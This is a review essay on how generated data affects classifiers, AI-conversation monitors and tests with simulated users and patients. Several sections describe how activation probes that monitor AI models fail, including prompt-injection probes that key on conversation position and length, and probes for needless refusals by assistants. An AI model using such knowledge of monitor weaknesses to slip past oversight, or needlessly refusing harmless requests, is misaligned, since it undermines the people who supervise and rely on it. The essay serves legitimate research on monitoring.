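The classifier trained on a larger share of unsafe prompts blocked more safe ones, as copying would predict, but the effect was very small. By the formula, raising the share from 7.18% to 50% should multiply the odds of "unsafe" by about 13, yet the two classifiers differed by only three missed unsafe prompts and four wrongly blocked safe ones. A classifier that is already confident about nearly every prompt can overstate the odds considerably without changing many decisions.

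Small differences can still matter at scale. If 7.18% of 10,000 requests were unsafe and these rates held, the model trained at the natural rate would block about 17 safe requests and miss 43 unsafe ones. The balanced model would block about 87 safe requests and miss 27 unsafe ones. A different threshold could probably bring either model's results closer to the other's.

The comparison doesn't isolate the base rate, because the natural dataset was also seven times larger. Training on it gave better precision at most levels of sensitivity, which a change in base rate alone should not do, so the additional safe prompts probably helped. Other features of the data can matter as much as the base rate. In the two balanced versions, which both had a base rate of 50%, adding generated prompts reduced wrongly blocked requests from nine to five, although it also doubled the amount of data.

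### Mixing generated and real network traffic

Uncontrolled proportions seem to have done much more harm in a computer security study. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) trained classifiers to recognise attacks in network traffic and tested them on real records. On their main dataset, macro-F1 was 0.97 with real training data and 0.96 with synthetic data, but only 0.87 with a mixture of the two. They attribute the drop to the share of harmless traffic, which was about 78% in the mixture, compared with 60% in the synthetic set. They argue that the higher share pushed the classifier towards calling traffic harmless.

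Their own figures make this explanation doubtful. If the synthetic part of the mixture was also 60% harmless, the real part must have been more than 78% harmless to bring the total to 78%. The classifier trained only on real data had therefore seen an even larger share of harmless traffic, yet it scored highest. Moving from 60% to 78% harmless traffic should also reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of only about 2.4, a modest change for a classifier that is right 98% of the time.

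On two other datasets, models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic data scored 0.98 and 0.96, the same as models trained on real data alone, while those trained only on synthetic data scored 0.52 and 0.24. Vela and Pellicer never varied the class shares while keeping everything else fixed, so the cause of the 0.87 remains unknown. Their advice to control the proportions of a combined dataset is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

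### Proportions that outlast training on real data

If real data limits distortion, later training on real cases should remove the effect of a generator's proportions. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They fine-tuned an image generator on chest scans of people with and without COVID-19 and used it to make two training sets. The matched set had the same mix of sex, age and diagnosis as the real training data. The balanced set had 2,000 images for each of the 20 combinations of these traits. They trained classifiers first on one of these sets, then on 1% to 100% of the 58,499 real images.

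The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, averaged over ten groups by sex and age. Classifiers trained first on the matched set scored about 0.12 lower than those trained first on the balanced set, regardless of how many real images were used afterwards. With only 585 real images, classifiers that started with the balanced set averaged 0.83 and scored 0.52 on their lowest-scoring group. Classifiers trained on all the real images and no synthetic ones averaged 0.78 and scored 0.17 on their lowest-scoring group.

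The synthetic data had a lasting effect, and the unrealistic proportions worked better, but the experiment doesn't show that the proportions alone caused the difference. Starting with the matched synthetic set also did worse than training on real images alone, although both used the same mix of patients, so something other than the proportions must have hurt performance. The second stage used a learning rate ten times smaller, which may have left the classifier too close to its starting point. The two synthetic sets also differed in size (58,499 and 40,000 images), and the experiment used only one generator and one dataset.

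The comparison with real data needs more caution than the comparison between the synthetic sets. The team trained the generator on the same held-out partition it names as the test data for these experiments, so the synthetic images may have carried some information about the test data.

The order of training mattered too. When the team trained on 500 real images and the 40,000 balanced synthetic ones together, the average score was 0.70 and the worst group's score was 0.16. In a matched comparison over five runs, training on the same synthetic images first and 585 real ones afterwards gave an average of 0.81 and a worst-group score of 0.52. Synthetic images outnumbered real ones 80 to 1 in the pooled set, whereas training on the real images alone at the end let them determine the decision boundary.

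### Models with no known training base rate

The correction formula needs the base rate that a model learned, which nobody has for a general-purpose model. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They substitute the model's *implicit prior* for the training base rate. The implicit prior is the model's average prediction over a sample of texts, so calculating it requires no labels.

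A model's implicit prior can differ greatly from the real proportions. In a set of financial news sentences, 59.5% were neutral. The commercial model Jev gave the neutral label an average probability of 41.0%, and the open model Nimble-9B gave it 22.7%.

Nimble-9B is a general model, Qwen3.5-9B, with an adapter that its developer trained on only 2,676 synthetic examples. The original model correctly recognised 64% of the neutral sentences, while Nimble recognised 36%, mostly because it called more of them positive. Nimble's macro-F1 was also 12 points lower. However, its probabilities were more accurate than the original's on two sets of requests to digital assistants. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may reflect a different idea of what counts as good financial news than the test does, but they couldn't check this because the training data isn't public. If they are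 right, counting labels would not have revealed the problem, because the labels would mean different things in the training examples and the test.

The team then resampled the test sets to simulate changes in the base rate and applied the expectation maximisation method of Saerens and colleagues, which needs a starting base rate. On financial news, Jev's calibration error was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 when the method started from the implicit prior, and 0.172 when it started from the true class shares. The true shares gave a worse result because the formula has to divide by the base rate that is consistent with the model's own probabilities, and this differs from the true base rate when a model has a lasting preference for some labels.

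A developer could make a similar mistake with a classifier trained on generated messages. Suppose half the training messages are emergencies, but the classifier behaves as if 20% were. If 1% of real messages are emergencies, a message the classifier rates as 80% likely to be an emergency has a corrected probability of about 14%. A developer who based the correction on the 50% share in the training data would get 4%.

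Labels helped much more than the implicit prior. On a set of hateful and offensive posts, the correction without labels reduced Jev's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on 1,921 labelled posts before applying the correction reduced it to 0.071. Most of the error was already present on the original test set, so the change in base rate did not cause it. These tests, like earlier tests of this method, changed only the class frequencies, so a developer could probably expect a smaller improvement in practice.

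### Correcting a model that lacks information

In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tried the correction under much worse conditions. They combined four American databases of mass shootings, trained classifiers to sort incidents by severity using three of them, and tested the classifiers on the fourth. One database, the Gun Violence Archive, doesn't record the type of location or the attacker's age, sex, race or mental health. The most severe class is also far rarer there, covering 2 of the archive's 6,162 incidents by one definition and 11 by another.

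Sharma and Sharma corrected the probabilities using the archive's true base rates, which a real user would not know. In this comparison, the classifier found none of the most severe incidents before or after the correction. When they removed the same five features from the other three databases, the share of severe incidents found fell to zero, from between 54% and 80%. They conclude that correcting the base rates could not help because the classifiers lacked the necessary information.

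The experiment with the missing features supports that conclusion better than the failed correction does. The severe class was rarer in the archive than in the training data, so the correction lowered that class's probability relative to the common classes. A classifier that had found no severe incidents was therefore very unlikely to start finding them. The correction could have done little more than reduce false alarms. On another database, it raised the share of severe predictions that were correct from 25% to 37% but lowered the share of severe incidents found from 34% to 25%.

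A generated dataset can leave a classifier in the same position even if no column is empty. This could happen, for example, if the generator never pairs calm descriptions of indigestion with heart attacks.

### Separating the causes

The formula reliably corrects a shift that multiplies all the odds by the same known factor. It works well for logistic regression on balanced data, and results from undersampling suggest that it would often work for other models when the training cases are otherwise realistic. Recalibration on labelled real cases can also correct a shift of unknown size and estimates that are too extreme. Neither method can separate two messages that the classifier gives the same score.

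It remains unclear how completely a classifier adopts the base rate of text written by a language model. None of these experiments changed only that base rate, and neither did Li and colleagues' comparison of Llama with GPT-4o-mini. A hospital could settle the question for its own system by training the same classifier several times on the same generated messages, weighting the emergencies to count as 1%, 10% or 50% of the total, and testing each version on a few thousand labelled real messages. If the odds on real messages rose as the formula predicts, the hospital could make the correction from label counts alone. If they rose less, it would need real labels to find the right factor.

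A second set of runs would keep emergencies at 10% and change only how many of them were mild. If ranking on real messages changed much more in these runs than in the first set, the hospital would do better to focus on the cases themselves than on the proportions. Repeating both sets with a final stage of training on 100, 1,000 and 3,000 real messages would show how much real data removes each effect.

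The same design would suit chat models, whose developers have to decide how many training examples should show a refusal or an "I don't know". Developers could keep the questions the same and vary the weight of those examples. If chat models behave like the classifiers above, the weight should matter little for questions that are clearly answerable or clearly unsafe and much more for borderline ones, so a test of only clear cases would miss most of the effect.

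## Do generated examples cover the cases met in use?

No generated dataset contains every kind of case that a classifier will meet. The gaps do little harm if the classifier can still recognise kinds of cases that were missing from its training data. Classifiers that monitor AI conversations are useful for testing whether it can, because developers train many of them mainly on generated text. Such a monitor might flag requests for help with a cyberattack, or situations in which a wrong answer could injure someone.

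### Probes and the shortage of real examples

Many of these monitors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's activations (its internal values) instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe needs very little extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that their probes used about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors that performed similarly.

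A probe still needs labelled examples, and the cases it should catch are usually rare. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, checked 5,000 texts from a system in use and found 8 that gave health advice, which their filter had to detect. Companies also tend to keep such records private. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a model that misbehaves so rarely that its developers have only one to three confirmed examples. The usual solution is to have a generator write example conversations.

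### How many examples a probe needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that do what the user asked. Four generators produced the training conversations, and each probe was trained on 10 to 590 of them. Checkervarty tested the probes on 6,462 other conversations, divided into 14 sets by type. The four high-stakes sets contain chatbot conversations, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to software agents. The six instruction sets each cover one way of failing to do what the user asked, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

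The scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Some concepts needed far more examples than others. When the generator's prompt described the kinds of conversation in the tests, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the score by at most 0.06 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies. The same cut lowered the score for instruction following by 0.08 to 0.21, depending on the generator.

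To compare the concepts, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the scores for each test set:

score(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the score the curve starts from, U is the score it approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The *half-gain size*, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. If k is 1, a probe trained on 80 examples has made 78% of its total improvement when m is 22, and 33% when m is 164.

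Changing the generator made little difference to the half-gain size. The concept and the test set together accounted for 42–45% of the variation in its logarithm, while the generator, the prompt and the language model that the probe read accounted for less than 10%. The medians are more reliable than the figure for any one set, because the plausible range of m spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves.

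### When one kind of conversation stands in for another

Instruction following might need more data simply because each of its failures is harder to learn. Checkervarty tested this by training probes on three versions of each dataset: only the tested kind of conversation, all kinds, and all kinds except the tested one. The table gives medians. "Real" examples come from the same public sources as the test sets. The transfer score is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

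| Concept and source | Half-gain size, tested kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds | Gain kept without the tested kind | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful, generated | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

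A single kind of instruction failure took barely more examples to learn than a single kind of high-stakes situation. The two datasets differed in how much examples of one kind helped with the others. Clinical documents helped a probe recognise a high-stakes request to a software agent, so nearly every example in that set was useful. But a probe trained on real examples of needless refusals performed close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure. Since that set had six kinds, about five sixths of its examples did little to help with any one of them.

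A likely reason is that a tornado warning and a heart operation both involve serious consequences, which a language model may represent similarly in different settings. By contrast, a needless refusal and an answer to the wrong question have little in common except that the user didn't get what they asked for. Checkervarty's measurements don't establish this explanation. The probes transferred much better for some concepts than for others, but the average direction separating positive from negative cases in the activations varied between kinds of case by about the same amount for all three concepts.

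Checkervarty offers a rule for estimating how much data a new concept needs. If there are K kinds and the transfer score is T, the half-gain size of a mixed dataset is roughly that of a single kind multiplied by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The multiplier is 1 when the kinds substitute for each other perfectly and K when they don't substitute at all. A developer can calculate it from generated data alone, but the result may be too low, because transfer scores were higher between generated kinds than between real ones for all three concepts in the table. For instruction following, the multiplier calculated from generated conversations is 3.0, while the measured one was about 6. The multiplier calculated from real conversations is 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. Generated kinds of conversation may resemble each other more than real kinds do. If so, a developer with only generated data will overestimate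 coverage.

### More examples, or better ones

The generator has to write every kind of example well, not only include it. Probes trained on real examples of the tested kind eventually reached a score of 0.99 or 1.00, while those trained on generated examples of that kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. According to Checkervarty, more examples of the same kind don't close this gap. The next table compares probes trained on all kinds together. The ranges cover the four generators.

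| Concept | 80 generated | 590 generated | 80 real | 170 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Harmful | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Instruction | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

For high-stakes situations, 80 generated conversations were at least as useful as 80 real ones. For harmful replies, 80 real conversations were more useful than 590 from any generator. For instruction following, 170 real conversations matched 590 from the best generator and clearly beat 590 from each of the other three.

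Both sides of this comparison had advantages that a developer might not have. The real examples came from the same sources as the tests, and some of their replies were artificial, such as refusals written from a template. The generators were given a description of every kind of conversation in the tests. When their prompt only defined the concept, the instruction probes scored between 0.67 and 0.79 with 590 examples. To decide when to stop training the probes on generated data, Checkervarty also used labelled conversations from the test sources (between 290 and 1,908 per concept), which a developer with no real data would not have.

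Generating many variations on a few real cases has a similar limit. Tyagi and Heimersheim started with 1 to 10 real spam emails and had a small version of GPT-4o write more. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other. Adding real, ordinary emails as negative examples worked better. With 1 to 10 spam examples, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a number matching the spam raised the average score by 0.045, though the benefit disappeared once there were 50 or more spam examples. Most developers have plenty of ordinary cases, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, so these numbers may not apply to subtler concepts.

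Kirch and others (2026) studied another mismatch, in which a probe learns from text that the monitored model did not write. Checkervarty reports that they found the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour". The method matters most for behaviours defined by the intent of a reply rather than its surface form, and Checkervarty considers instruction following to be among these. Kirch and others also concluded that probes may need much more varied training data to work in a new domain.

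### What a ranking score leaves out

Checkervarty's results can't show what share of a probe's alarms would be false in use. Half the cases in every test set are positive, and AUROC would be the same if only one in a thousand were, because it compares positive and negative cases in pairs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example in which the share of alarms that are justified falls from 47.6% to 8.3% as attacks drop from 1% of interactions to 0.1%, with no change in AUROC.

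The earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues shows that a probe can have a good ranking score and still miss many of the cases it was trained to detect. They trained probes for high-stakes situations on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, mostly of text written by people. The average AUROC was above 0.91, which is impressive for probes trained only on generated text. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. At that threshold, about 30% of the conversations it flagged would be high-stakes if 1% of all conversations were, and about 4% if only 0.1% were.

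Even these figures may be optimistic. The team removed conversations with ambiguous stakes from both the training and test sets, so the tests had few of the borderline cases that cause the spectrum effect. The team had also tried to remove giveaway words from the training data, but the probe still raised a false alarm about someone who went through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The alarm stopped when they deleted the word "emergency".

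Adding just 32 real conversations from the same source as the test improved the probes considerably, and with more of them the probes overtook the best language-model monitor the team had tried. The generated conversations still helped even when 256 real ones were added. As in the experiment with chest scans, training on generated data first and real data afterwards worked slightly better than mixing them.

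### Harmless cases that look harmful

A model trained on every kind of harmful case can still learn the wrong distinction if the harmless cases differ too much from the harmful ones. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that detect instructions planted in the emails, files and web pages an AI agent reads. The standard training data comes from simulated tasks, with harmless examples taken from other points in the same attacked conversations. Planted text tends to arrive at predictable points and makes what the agent reads longer. A simple classifier using only the lengths of the texts and the position in the conversation scored between 0.91 and 0.98, without access to the agent's activations.

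Kale and Vishwanath then tested the standard probes on the same moments with the planted text removed. In applications from the training data, the median probe flagged 80% of these harmless cases and 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. After the researchers added both kinds of example to the training data, these rates fell to 17% and 11%, and the probes became better at ranking real attacks above their harmless counterparts. False alarms also fell in applications outside the training data, but there the share of attacks caught depended on the language model and the threshold.

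The improvement came from choosing harmless cases that differed from the attacks only in the feature the probe was supposed to detect. A generator can easily write such pairs. The hospital's developer could ask it for two messages that both mention chest discomfort after a meal, only one of which describes a heart attack. Someone with medical knowledge would have to check that the messages differ in the way that matters.

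### From the test set to real traffic

Google's probes for its Gemini models show how much the rate of false alarms depends on the kind of harmless traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows how often three of them flagged harmless text.

| Probe | Short coding prompts | Security questions | Long conversations about security | Very long coding prompts |
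|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chosen design | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Simple average over the text | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Highest scores in the text | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% |

"Long conversations" here are those with several turns, even if they contain few words. The chosen design would flag about 0.8% of harmless traffic if 1% of that traffic were short security questions and the rest were short coding prompts. If security questions made up a fifth of the traffic, it would flag 1.9%. A developer therefore needs realistic proportions of each kind of harmless case too.

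The last column shows what can happen when training data leaves out a whole kind of case, as none of these three probes had trained on very long prompts. The third relies on the highest scores anywhere in the text, and a prompt of several hundred thousand words probably creates many more chances for a misleading one to appear. Better design can partly make up for the missing examples. A probe found by automated search and trained only on shorter prompts had a weighted error of 2.53%. A probe that had also trained on long prompts had an error of 2.38%, but training it took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless conclude that probes need both varied training data and a good design to work across all these shifts.

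*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI, an American developer, trained on 52,387 conversations. About half were real conversations from deployment, a third were generated, and the rest came from outside suppliers. At the same thresholds, the probe did worse on the deployment data than on the generated data, so a test on generated conversations alone would have overstated its performance. Within the generated data, what the probe learned in simulated software environments mostly carried over to working ones, but it needed the deployment and supplier examples to cover cases beyond that data.

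Unlike Checkervarty's probes, this probe was still improving at about a million labelled passages. It was larger, and it had to locate the harmful passage within conversations typically 19,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The score that kept improving also covered only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. Eighty examples may be enough to rank clear cases well but far too few for a monitor that must almost never interrupt innocent users.

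A test full of difficult harmless cases can make a monitor look worse than it would be in ordinary use. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in its main test, many of which were about security, but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Even at that lower rate, if one session in a thousand were harmful and the probe caught every one, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

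### A filter that improved with generated data

The health-advice filter is the clearest case of generated data helping on real traffic. It checks what a language model writes, so Cheng and colleagues generated training data of the same kind. They took texts from public datasets, asked a model what question each text might answer, and had the model answer that question. People labelled one representative answer in each cluster of similar answers, and the rest of the cluster received the same label.

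They tested four versions of the filter on the 5,000 real texts. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Training data | False-positive rate | False alarms | Missed advice (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic datasets | 3.88% | 194 | 1 |
| Generated only | 2.46% | 123 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.70% | 35 | 3 |
| Mixture, then generated only | 2.86% | 143 | 0 |

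The filter trained only on generated text had about a third fewer false alarms than the one trained on academic data, and the filter trained on a mixture of the two had fewer still. The test included only eight real pieces of advice, so it is very weak evidence about which filter misses the fewest. The filter trained on the mixture may have fewer false alarms partly because it flags less text overall.

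A benchmark with different proportions gave a different ranking. In the public test that Cheng and colleagues used, 60% of the texts contain health advice. The version trained in two stages had the highest accuracy of the four on that test, at 85%, and the mixture had the lowest, at 76%. A developer relying on that benchmark would have chosen a filter with four times as many false alarms on real traffic.

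Generated data had an unusual advantage for training this filter, because the real texts also came from language models. The habits of wording that make a generated patient message unrealistic probably helped here. A monitor for text written by people would not get the same benefit.

### When variety can replace real examples

Generating many kinds of case is a reasonable substitute for collecting real ones when the generator writes each kind realistically and the kinds share a feature that the classifier can learn from any of them. High-stakes situations come close to meeting both conditions. Instruction following doesn't, because each kind of failure needs its own examples and the generators wrote some of them poorly. The hospital's "emergency" category could resemble either one. If a classifier trained without stroke examples can recognise a stroke from the alarm in the patient's message,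 variety will help a great deal. If patients describe their strokes calmly, as a numb hand or trouble finding words, the developer will need examples of strokes in particular.

An experiment could settle this by keeping the number of generated messages at 500 while increasing the kinds of emergency they cover from one to ten, then repeating each run with 30 and 100 real messages added. The hospital would set every classifier's threshold to flag 1% of real routine messages and count how many real emergencies of each kind it caught. The most informative count would be for kinds of emergency that none of the generated messages covered. If the classifier caught more of these as the generated messages became more varied, variety would be substituting for real data.

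The main expense would be finding enough emergencies, since a random sample of 10,000 messages might contain only 100. It would cost less to label mostly the messages that a first classifier rates as risky. The hospital would also need to label a random sample of the lower-rated messages and weight it to match their share of all messages, because any kind of emergency that the generator left out is most likely to be among them.

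## Do tests on generated cases predict results with real people?

Many developers test their systems on generated cases instead of real ones. Whether this is good enough depends on what they want to know. They may want a *ranking* to choose between two systems, an *absolute score* such as the share of customers a system will help, or the *frequency of a failure* such as how often a chatbot will overlook an emergency once the public is using it.

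A ranking is the least demanding of these. Write a system's score on a generated test as

test score = real score + b + e,

where b is an error the test makes for every system and e is an error specific to one system. If the test is 12 points too easy for everyone, b is 12 points and cancels when a developer compares two systems. Only a difference in e can put them in the wrong order. An absolute score is wrong by the full b + e. The frequency of a failure is also an absolute score, but usually a tiny one, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point can make it many times too high or too low.

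### Simulated customers

Some of the best evidence on absolute scores comes from τ-bench, a test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) in customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout.

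The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% at the highest. A developer who relied on the models with the highest rate would expect 22 failures in every 100 conversations instead of 36. The table compares messages from one simulated customer, GPT-4o, with those from people.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
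|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their information at once, so the agent didn't have to work out what was missing. One might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a real person would mention a return and give a first name.

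Simulators that sounded more like people did not necessarily predict the agent's success better. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success with a simulator and with people. Separate groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points on this measure. The gap for GPT-4o as a simulator was about 10 points, nearly as small, although its style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's. The gap for HumanLike-7B, a model trained to behave more like a person, was 22 points, probably because it followed the role-playing instructions poorly.

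Even if a test predicted the 63.6% exactly, we would learn little about how many customers were satisfied. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, people considered 71% successful, and of those it marked as passes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Using a language model as the judge didn't solve this, as GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale.

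The score also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

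Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They grouped tasks by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, from zero to five, and chose three from each group, which set the simulated average at 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Within the six groups, the simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 15 points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated rate was 60%.

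The way the team chose the tasks probably explains part of the surprising success on the hardest ones. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks with no successes are easier than they look. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because 60% is already slightly below the simulated average for all the tasks.

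The simulator also represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated average was almost exactly right for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap at each level was 13 points for speakers of Standard American English, and 19 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants.

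Failures in simulated conversations may also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with real people. Most of the failures with real people began with something the customer misunderstood, left out or got wrong.

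### Making simulated users more realistic

Simulated users also differ from people in similar ways outside customer service. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulation methods with 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, from computer hardware to mental health. Each simulated user had the same task as a real one. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six methods that prompted a general-purpose model produced between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. The team concludes that tests with such users may make a chatbot look better than it is, though the study didn't measure the effect on chatbots' scores.

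Describing the user in more detail doesn't always make a simulation more realistic. In this comparison, a persona suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, made all three prompted models wordier than the plain instruction to act as a human user did. GPT-5.2 went from 659 words to 2,102. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings about real customers. It made some of GPT-5-mini's behavior more human, but on 50 tasks the average gap in the agent's success grew from 18 points to 29.

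Details taken from real conversations helped more. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine assistants to solve a mathematics problem or write a document. They had GPT-4o extract a profile of each person from the conversation, including message length, grammar and prior knowledge, and then simulate that person. The profiles brought ratings of the assistants closer to people's own ratings. The test favoured the simulator, because each profile came from the same conversation it was imitating. A developer without real conversations could not have written these profiles.

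### Simulated patients

Simulated patients can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. *The Average Patient* (2026) studies 17 models that fill in psychiatric questionnaires as if they were patients. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. Real people with the same total can have different symptoms, such as poor sleep in one person and feelings of worthlessness in another. The models tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level, and across the questionnaires their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same totals. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, every model reported all of the first eight symptoms on at least 99% of its forms.

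An agent that interviews such patients never has to notice that a symptom is absent, so the test can't show whether it would. The test may also mark correct answers as wrong. Models told to play mildly depressed patients had a median total score of 12, above the mild range of 5 to 9, so an agent that judged such a patient accurately would disagree with the assigned severity. The agent placed about a quarter of the simulated patients in the intended range when they were given only a severity level, and about half when each was given a real person's symptom profile.

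The same paper offers evidence on whether it is fair to use people acting a part as the standard of comparison, as the customer-service studies did. It uses data from an experiment in which uninjured students pretended to have an injury for money. On a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma, they answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, while models playing injured students did so at most 0.37 times as often. Only 39 students pretended, and they filled in only that questionnaire, but the result suggests that actors are much better substitutes for patients than language models are.

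Simulated patients in therapy also recover too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models playing depressed patients with the patients in conversations between people, many of which were acted. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages described a problem without much reflection. The simulated patients began to move past this at around the third turn and soon became more positive. A therapy chatbot tested on them could therefore appear effective even if its replies didn't help.

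How clearly a simulated patient communicates can considerably change a medical model's diagnostic accuracy. In *VeriSim* (2026), three models lost 16 to 22 percentage points when simulated patients became harder to understand. Both kinds of patient were artificial, so the result doesn't show which is closer to patients in a real clinic. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 39 clinical benchmarks in which models scored up to 90% on questions of medical knowledge but about 45% on tasks closer to practice.

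Bean and others (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom could consult one of three language models. The revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that people with a model were no better than the control group at deciding what to do and worse at identifying the relevant conditions, although the models did well on their own. People gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the suggestions. A test that gives the model a complete written case would miss both problems. The participants were not ill themselves, so the results may not fully carry over to patients.

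### When the order of systems survives

Rankings change less than scores in several of these comparisons. The three medical models in *VeriSim* ranked in the same order with clear and unclear patients, although the top two were less than a point apart both times. In the study by Dou and colleagues, the rank correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With profiles from real conversations, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.61 means that about 72% of pairs are in the right order and 0.77 means about 79%, compared with 50% by chance.

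These correlations probably overstate how well a simulator separates similar assistants. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 combinations, each pairing an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, so some of the agreement may come from hard problems that lower every assistant's ratings. For documents, people also rated the assistants about equally, except for two small models that they rated lower and that any reasonable test might place last.

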